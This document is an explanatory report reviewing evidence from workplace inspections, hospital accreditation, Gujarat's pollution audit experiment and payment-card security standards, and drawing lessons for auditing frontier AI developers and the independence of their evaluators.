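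A regulator of frontier AI developers would have so few companies to watch that it could visit all of them every year. The difficulty would be how much a company could save by breaking a rule. Some controls are cheap, but a rule that delays the release of a major model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. If the delay costs $500 million and the inspector has a 50% chance of detecting the violation, a fine below $1 billion would not deter a company that considers only money. The power to stop the release would probably deter it better than a fine, since it takes away what the company hoped to gain.

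Research on enforcement, such as *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the inspected firm, from general deterrence, the effect of possible inspection on firms. Nearly all the good evidence concerns specific deterrence.

### Random inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent interval 2.1 to 17.7), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3).

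This study is more useful than most because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. Inspectors normally go where there has been an accident or a complaint, and injury rates tend to drop after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the effect of inspections.

Levine (2012) explains in testimony to a congressional subcommittee that the researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep for OSHA, because inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. An evaluation based on the logs would have wrongly suggested that the fines increased injuries.

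Levine's study, whose title includes the phrase "no detectable job loss", estimated that inspections raised employment by 2.7 percent (−0.5 to 5.8), which makes a substantial loss of jobs unlikely. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero, but its interval runs from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so the study could have missed a serious loss of business. Over the study period, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

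Levine also calculates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. About $33,000 of that is the estimated fall in compensation costs. The rest is based on a survey in which business executives guessed how many dollars of indirect cost accompany each dollar of direct cost, so it is much less reliable than the figure for the fall in injuries.

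In his testimony, Levine compares the study to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's review classes it as a well-conducted non-experimental study and rates its causal evidence as moderate, for two reasons. The researchers knew which firms the agency had inspected but not the full list from which it had drawn them, so they had to build a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the random list, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the comparison group. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which is reassuring.

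A second study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), makes the result more credible. It used a federal programme in which OSHA allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The two studies share their authors but cover different regulators and workplaces. The federal programme targeted sites with two to four times the average US injury rate, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a description of the study by its funder, Arnold Ventures. Together, the studies suggest that inspections reduce injuries at dangerous workplaces by roughly a tenth.

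Neither result provides much evidence about general deterrence. Levine acknowledges that the California study cannot measure how the threat of inspection affects uninspected firms. If that threat also made the comparison firms safer, the study understates the inspection programme's total effect.

### Choosing where to inspect

Random inspection is useful for measurement and hard to game, but it sends many inspectors to workplaces where they can prevent few injuries. OSHA, like many agencies, has favored inspecting workplaces with bad records. Johnson and colleagues trained machine-learning models on the federal data to estimate the effect of assigning the same number of inspections differently. Inspecting the workplaces where the models predicted the largest reduction in injuries would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did, and inspecting those with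 the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The Regulatory Review puts the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

These estimates are calculated from past data, not from a trial in which OSHA adopted the new rules. Firms might also change their behavior once they understood a new rule, and a firm that learned it had a low score would have less to fear from neglecting safety. Keeping a share of inspections random limits that problem because every firm still has some chance of being inspected.

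Injury records can send inspectors to the wrong firms. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how targeting by injury rate leads inspectors to many firms that turn out to comply fully, while missing firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. AI developers would usually fall into that last group. For example, if no thefts are known, a developer that protects its model weights poorly has the same record as one that protects them well.

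The machine-learning approach does not transfer directly either, because it drew on data from tens of thousands of workplaces and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator could still apply the idea inside each company. It would send auditors to the systems where a fault would do the most harm and where the company could fix the problems they found, and it would choose some systems at random. The random audits would gradually produce the data that a targeting rule needs.

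### Surprise visits to hospitals

In the United States, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most hospitals, sends surveyors without warning every 18 to 36 months. The surveyors watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used the timing of these visits as a natural experiment, comparing patients with public Medicare insurance who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

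Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower in survey weeks (interval 0.01 to 0.22), and 0.38 points lower at major teaching hospitals (0.03 to 0.74). Both intervals come close to zero. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes the shuffled dates produced. With about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks, the main estimate corresponds to roughly 290 fewer deaths over five years, with an interval of about 25 to 540.

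Hospitals did not know the inspection date, so they could not easily have scheduled patients around it, and the numbers and types of admissions were similar in both periods. AcademyHealth, a professional body for health-services researchers, notes in a commentary that the near-random timing makes a causal interpretation more plausible than usual, although the study is still observational.

It is less clear which aspects of care improved. The researchers found no significant change in the infections and other safety indicators they tracked, although these are close to what surveyors look at. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, reports the researchers' suggestion that staff were more alert because surveyors were watching (a Hawthorne effect). If so, the surveyors reduced deaths in a way their list of requirements did not capture, and an auditor who measured only the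 listed steps would have seen no effect.

Deaths fell at the start of survey weeks and returned to their earlier level when the surveyors left, according to a US government summary of the work by Barnett and colleagues. A hospital has at most one such week in about 78, so even a real effect of this kind does very little for the average patient. However, if hospitals keep standards higher all year because they know a visit will come at some point, deaths fall in the survey weeks and the surrounding weeks alike, and comparing the two does not reveal the effect.

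In California, by contrast, the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. One explanation is that workplace inspectors often make a firm change something physical, such as bolting a guard to a saw, and the guard stays there after they leave, while extra alertness fades unless someone keeps it up. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, an AI regulator would get more lasting results from findings that require changes to how systems are built, such as removing a network connection, than from findings that require staff to watch their logs more closely. Inspectors would still need to recheck built-in changes, because system configurations drift over time.

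None of these studies compared surprise visits with announced ones, so the case for surprise rests mainly on argument. Advance notice lets an organisation reduce p, the share of faulty items, for the day of the visit. Surprise is therefore most valuable for checking settings that staff can change quickly. An administrator can withdraw excessive access rights in minutes and restore them the next day, while rebuilding a badly designed network takes months. Inspectors need surprise less if they can read past records that nobody can alter.

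### Accredited hospitals and state-inspected ones

A US hospital that wants Medicare payments can either pay a private organisation to accredit it or undergo inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection, covering 4.2 million admissions in total.

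| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.8) |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.3) |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% | −0.3 (−1.6 to 1.2) |

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. The result in the first row (P = 0.03) missed the stricter threshold they had set in advance because they were testing four outcomes (P below 0.0125). Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

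This study cannot show that outside checks don't work, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because every hospital in it had outside checks. It compares annual, unannounced inspections by state agencies with visits by private accreditors, who must come at least once every three years. It finds little difference between the two, so both may be useful or neither may be.

*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column by Pellegrini in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, defends accreditation with another objection to the comparison. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals take the sickest patients, and billing data do not record how sick a patient is. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, teaching status and other illnesses, but adjustment is unreliable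 where the groups barely overlap. The objection is strong, but Pellegrini weakens it by multiplying the same differences by 3 million patients to credit accreditation with 12,000 fewer deaths, an estimate that also fails if the groups are too different to compare.

The bias could also run the other way. Lam and colleagues note that hospitals with more money are more likely to choose accreditation, and they may have better results even without it. Similarly, members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates well below the average for their industries, but Levine points out that a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying.

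Wider reviews are more favourable, but they count weak and strong studies alike. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that looked at patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, 5 reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. Pellegrini cites a count by the Joint Commission, which sells accreditation, in which 79 percent of 170 articles favoured accreditation or certification. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* had a stronger design, following hospitals over time against a comparison group. It found no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths that it could not fully explain. The evidence that private accreditation itself saves lives is therefore weak, possibly in part because of who pays the examiner.

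### Telling people how they are doing

In health research, "audit and feedback" means measuring how often a doctor follows a recommended practice, comparing the figure with a target and showing the doctor the result. It is gentler than an inspection and usually carries no penalty. It is also by far the best-tested form of checking. *Audit and feedback* (2025), the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, includes 292 randomised studies. The review rates 46 percent of them at low risk of bias and 39 percent at high risk.

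The typical effect is small but useful. The 2012 edition, which covered 140 trials, found a median gain of 4.3 percentage points in the share of cases where professionals did what they should. The middle half of the results ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to 16 points.

Some of that spread seems to depend on how the feedback is designed. In its summary of the latest findings, OHRI, the Ottawa research institute to which several of the review's authors belong, says feedback works better when it gives individuals their own figures instead of a team average, compares them with the best performers, involves respected colleagues and arrives in more than one form. It also works better when there is plenty of room for improvement. These conclusions come mostly from comparisons between trials, which may differ in other ways, so they are less certain than the finding that feedback helps at all.

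An AI developer could give this kind of feedback by showing each team lead the share of their team's test runs that had a confirmed network restriction, alongside the share for the company's best team. This would be inexpensive, and every run would add data. But the trials mainly measured whether professionals changed their practice, and the childbirth trial in India showed that better practice does not always mean fewer deaths. Feedback also depends on honest figures, and people have more reason to falsify them once a regulator attaches penalties.

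### Rare and severe events

If the 2.4 injuries prevented per site in the federal OSHA study were 9 percent of the total, an average site would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. That is enough for researchers to detect a change across a modest group of sites. Serious thefts of model weights are far too rare for a study of that size to detect a change.

By a rough calculation, if inspections halved the risk of a serious theft, a study would need about 47 thefts among uninspected developers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The five developers imagined earlier, each with a 10 percent chance of a theft per year, would suffer one about every two years, so the study would take more than 90 years. It would also need a second group of five developers to inspect. A 9 percent fall in risk would be practically impossible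 to detect.

Evidence about common harms may also mislead when applied to rare ones. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Explosions have different causes from falls and cuts, so a company can reduce everyday injuries while neglecting explosion risks. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce minor security incidents, such as lost laptops, without making it harder for a capable state to steal its model weights.

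The detection formula is the most applicable to AI developers, because it concerns faulty controls, and a developer has thousands of controls to sample even if it rarely suffers a disaster. The deterrence argument applies in part. It works for a developer that expects to pay for its violations, but a large enough accident could cause more damage than the company is worth, and the threat of a fine afterwards would add little deterrence. Regulators would therefore have to penalise missing controls before an accident happens. The 9 percent figure from the workplace studies should not be applied to AI developers, because it depends on what kinds of injury happen at dangerous workplaces and how many of them an inspector can foresee.

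A regulator could test how inspections affect security practice by choosing at random which data centres receive an unannounced visit in the first six months and which receive one later. At the end of the six months, it would compare the share of servers with correct access settings in the two groups. With thousands of servers at each site and enough sites to compare, the trial could produce a result within a year, and later measurements could show how quickly any change fades. The regulator would still need engineering judgement, and tests in which hired attackers try to break in, to assess whether better settings prevent thefts.

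## Who pays the auditor and how that changes the findings

An inspection reduces harm only if the inspector reports what she finds. The inspectors in the randomised workplace studies worked for the government, but in most private auditing the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors working under this arrangement often made up their results. When researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had a second team check their work, the reports became much more accurate and the worst polluters cut their emissions. The evidence on how this arrangement affects audits of AI developers so far consists of testimony and argument.

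### The conflict of interest

The deterrence formula for companies also applies to auditors. An auditor's gain from a favourable report, B, may be a renewed contract, more consulting work or, at worst, a bribe. If a false report has a chance q of being exposed, and she would then lose future income V, honesty is more profitable when q × V is greater than B. If V is $2 million, lying is profitable for any gain above $20,000 when the chance of exposure is 1 percent, and for any gain above $400,000 when it is 20 percent.

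Even an honest auditor can lean towards a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

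Auditors paid by their clients have some incentive to be honest, because nobody values the signature of an auditor who approves everything. This is the usual defence of client-paid auditing, and even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a client that wants a clean report will look for an auditor known to be lenient, and reputation disciplines auditors only if outsiders eventually learn which reports were false. Someone who drinks from a polluted river may find out that it is polluted, but outsiders may never learn that an auditor overlooked a weakness in how an AI developer stores its model weights.

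### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

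Audit prices suggested that these rules were not working. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a genuine audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Plants in the comparison group kept hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the other group had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid these auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.

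They also introduced back-checks, which are independent repeat measurements that test whether an auditor reported truthfully. Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that the colleges would recheck a random 20 percent of their readings, but not which ones.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They then averaged these scores, and zero counted as a perfect match. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. A weakness of the formula is that overstating one pollutant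 could cancel out understating another.

#### False reports

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some comparison plants to measure false reporting under the old system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. The starkest results were for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the comparison plants met the legal limit, but 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors put 73 percent of their readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit presumably attracted less attention than a remarkably low one.

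Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the back-check readings in the comparison group were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut that excess by 23 points (95 percent interval about 16 to 31), or roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. For boiler smoke, auditors under the new rules placed 39 percent of their readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-check readings.

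Some audit firms worked for both plants under the new rules and plants under the old ones, and these firms were less likely to report compliance at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors joining the scheme. The finding also suggests that certifying auditors' competence, as Gujarat already did, does little if they have reason to lie.

#### Emissions

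About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (interval 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, puts the overall reduction at 28 percent.

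This result is less secure than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant. They argue that the high readings are real, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also dirty.

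The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under a tenth of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely.

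#### Which part worked

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The clearest separate evidence concerns the accuracy bonuses. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomise the introduction of the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump.

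Each part also prevents a problem that the others would allow. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. With back-checks alone, auditors would still compete for a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. In the formula, a fixed fee and random assignment reduce B, back-checks raise q, and a well-paid job that an auditor can lose raises V.

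A tentative estimate puts the cost of the reforms at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but it relies on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution. The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the evaluation. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

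### More inspections of the same kind

Sending more government inspectors, a simpler remedy than changing the audits, raised compliance only slightly in a test the same team ran at the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants in Gujarat.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on plants it suspected. Half of all plants had less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could have ten. The inspections it chose found more extreme violators than the random ones did. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from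 a simulation, not a trial comparing the two policies, but it agrees with the American research on targeting workplace inspections.

In the Gujarat experiments, assigning auditors at random helped because it kept plants from choosing lenient ones, but assigning inspections at random did not help because it ignored what the regulator knew about where the pollution was. A regulator of AI developers could therefore choose which systems to examine and still use a lottery to decide which auditor examines them. The inspection study also found that the regulator had poor information on pollution, so accurate audits might have improved its choice of plants to inspect.

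### Auditors in supply chains

Large brands send private auditors to the factories that make their clothes, toys and electronics. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, carried out by one large auditing company at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

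The study had no back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A factory on its second visit from the same auditor may have fixed the problems she found on the first, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not. Such differences between factories explain the training result less easily, unless the auditing company sent its weaker teams to better factories. The payment result is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial but covers far more countries and industries.

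Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor might miss more because she tends to look where she looked last time and may have grown friendly with the managers. Inexperience is a separate problem, since auditors have to learn skills such as how to detect child labour in a factory when no children are there during the visit. If these explanations are right, the best auditor is an experienced person who is new to the site. An AI regulator could get closer to that by moving experienced evaluators between developers than by replacing them with novices.

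Even a widely respected standard can fail if the auditor does poor work. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

### An overseer for auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new private, non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. The law also restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, but companies still pay their own auditors. Three former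 heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that rule out of the law.

The board's inspectors re-examine the auditor's files for a selection of audits. Two decades after the reform, they still found that the auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct, so these rates do not measure how many companies published false accounts. They also do not describe the average audit, because the board selects some audits that look risky.

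Differences between countries offer some evidence about whether auditing would be worse without the board. Some governments did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This suggests that oversight makes auditors more willing to report bad news, although the countries may have differed in other ways.

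A review of files is also a weaker test than a back-check, because an auditor who invents a smoke reading and documents it neatly may pass the review but fail a second measurement at the chimney.

### AI evaluators

The specialised groups that assess frontier AI, and would audit its developers, employed only a few hundred people in total in early 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The other groups get most of their money from philanthropists and the developers themselves.

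Developers also hire conventional security auditors, a much larger and older trade whose clients usually choose and pay them. The Gujarat evidence applies most directly to these firms, because they often confirm specific, measurable controls for a fee. Specialised evaluators depend on developers most for access, so even an evaluator that takes no payment needs the developer to let it test the next model. These evaluators negotiate private contracts with each developer, which can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

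CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two laws about AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

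These statements are good evidence that evaluators feel the pressure, particularly as Saurous had no obvious reason to volunteer a weakness in his own field. They do not show that METR or anyone else has softened a finding. The Gujarat regulator was in a similar position before the experiment. Officials, auditors and plant operators all believed that the audits were unreliable, but nobody knew how unreliable until the researchers measured emissions from the same chimneys again.

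In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Having several groups examine the same system would provide an informal back-check, because an evaluator that overlooked an obvious fault would risk having a rival report it. That protection would be weaker if all the groups feared losing access.

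### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the proposed remedies, all of it from other fields, differs considerably in strength.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fees from a common pool | Gujarat trial | Tested only as part of a package |
| Auditors assigned at random | Gujarat trial | Tested only as part of a package |
| Back-checks | Gujarat trial | Tested only as part of a package |
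| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution rose when bonuses began in Gujarat | Nobody randomised the timing |
| Rotation of auditors | Returning supply-chain auditors recorded fewer violations | Factories may have fixed earlier faults |
| An overseer of auditors | Foreign auditors open to US inspection reported more problems | Countries differ in other ways |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. She compares the present system to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and large business customers, but recommend none yet because the evidence is thin. Insurers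 would want an accurate estimate of the risk they cover, but would have less reason to care about a disaster whose cost far exceeded their coverage limit.

Paying auditors from pooled fees would not stop a developer from refusing entry to a critical evaluator. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about three in ten plants still filed none. Pooled fees would probably need a similar legal duty to be audited, so that a developer could not avoid a strict auditor by skipping the audit.

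**Assigned auditors** would remove that choice more directly, and a California expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning them. A lottery would be harder to run than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators specialise, so a draw across the whole field might send a biology group to inspect a computing cluster. The draw would have to be limited to groups with the right skills, and some subjects may have only one or two. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business takes time, as it would at an AI developer.

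In a **back-check**, a second team repeats a random sample of the auditor's tests. Back-checks suit controls that two people can measure in the same way, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet. If an auditor falsified ten results and the second team repeated a random fifth of all tests, the chance that it would repeat at least one of the falsified tests is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the auditor skewed only one important judgement, the chance that the second team would repeat that test is 20 percent, so it should always repeat the most important tests.

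Timing is a bigger difficulty, because AI systems can change within days and two honest teams auditing at different times may get different results. Duflo and colleagues could tell lies from ordinary variation because they had hundreds of readings and the auditors' errors were mostly in one direction. With only a handful of AI audits a year, a team rechecking an audit would need a saved copy of the system as the first auditor found it. Having so few repeated measurements also makes it hard to pay auditors bonuses for accuracy, except on routine checks that produce many results.

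Rotating auditors has the weakest record as a remedy on its own. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at the same plant, and false reports were still widespread. But rotation may help keep auditors from becoming too close to the people they audit. That risk would grow if evaluators worked inside an AI company for months at a time, as some current proposals suggest. They would see much more than visitors do, but they would also share offices and meals with the people they were judging. Replacing them on a staggered schedule would regularly bring in new evaluators while keeping some knowledge of the systems in the team.

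**An overseer of auditors** would be useful no matter who pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the American board that oversees accounting auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because the field is small, the overseer would have to recruit from the same few hundred people it supervised, and some inspectors would be judging former colleagues. It would also need the right to enter AI companies and repeat tests. Otherwise, it could review only what auditors chose to write down.

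Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that when the law requires an assessment, companies tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This objection applies to all six remedies. The Gujarat results partly support it, because plants slightly over the limits barely improved. But the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, even though they had not volunteered for the reform. Relying on cooperation would leave out the least willing developers, which may also be the ones that most need an audit.

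## Whether required security standards reduce breaches

An honest auditor can establish whether a company has the controls that a standard requires, but not whether those controls keep intruders out. Businesses have worked under required security standards for about two decades, and their computer systems are far more like those of AI developers than an operating theatre or a boiler chimney is, but there appears to be no randomised trial of whether requiring a standard reduces breaches. The existing evidence suggests that a few basic controls stop many common attacks. The evidence is much weaker on whether forcing companies to adopt and certify those controls reduces thefts.

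### Counting breaches

Companies miss many breaches and have reasons to keep quiet about others. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), a study of American hospitals, cites an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. A standard that improves logging can therefore look harmful even when it prevents breaches. Suppose a group of companies has 100 breaches a year and discovers 10 of them. If a new standard halves the number of breaches but raises the discovery rate to 30 percent, the recorded number rises from 10 to 15.

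Careful companies also tend to get certified first, because they already have most of the controls and need few changes to qualify. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones therefore raises the same selection problem as comparing accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones.

A third difficulty, which hardly arises in medicine, is that attackers can move to easier targets. Suppose a group of 100 certified companies and a group of 100 uncertified ones would each have had 10 breaches without the standard. If the standard leads attackers to redirect five of those attacks to uncertified companies, the certified group has 5 breaches and the uncertified group has 15. A researcher would find that certified companies had two-thirds fewer breaches, although the total was still 20.

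An attacker who wants the weights of one particular AI model cannot switch to a less secure company, but can look for another route into the same one, perhaps through a supplier or an employee. Closing one route may therefore change how the theft happens without making it much less likely.

### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses of any size that store, process or transmit card data. The big card brands wrote it in 2004 and enforce it mainly through contracts. They can fine a business's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the business. The standard has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, which are divided into more than 200 detailed ones.

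Merchants that handle more card transactions are checked more closely. Those with more than six million Visa or Mastercard transactions a year need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an outside firm approved by the card industry's council. Most smaller merchants complete a self-assessment questionnaire, and many must also pass a quarterly automated scan. The merchant chooses and pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable.

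#### Compliance between assessments

The best-known figures on how long compliance lasts come from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells compliance assessments. According to its *Payment Security Report*, 55 percent of the clients it checked between yearly assessments in 2016 still met every requirement, compared with 28 percent in 2019 and 43 percent in 2020. Verizon's clients are not a random sample of merchants, and the company benefits when businesses worry about lapses, but most companies outside its client list probably did not do much better.

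These figures could be this low even if most companies were careful, because a single missing control makes the whole company non-compliant. Suppose a company has 250 controls, and each works 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. All 250 will be working at once about 29 percent of the time (0.995²⁵⁰). A regulator of AI developers would learn more from a record of which controls failed, and for how long, than from a pass or fail result.

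Rahaman, Wang and Yao scanned 1,203 shopping websites for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019) and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification.

#### Breaches at certified companies

Several companies lost card data soon after passing an assessment. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate in February 2008, while thieves were already inside its network collecting about 4.2 million card numbers. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in April 2008 and lost data on more than 100 million cards that year. The retailer Target passed in September 2013. Within about two months, thieves had installed malware on its tills, and they took 40 million card numbers.

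The card industry replied that these companies had stopped complying by the time of the theft. In 2009 Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, then restored it after a new assessment. In 2017 Verizon made a similar claim about the nearly 300 card breaches it had investigated since 2010.

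The reply may well be true in every case, since lapses are so common. If compliance had no effect on breaches and only 29 percent of companies complied on a given day, 71 percent of breached companies would still be non-compliant. Verizon's claim is interesting because about 87 of 300 breached companies should then have been compliant, and Verizon found none.

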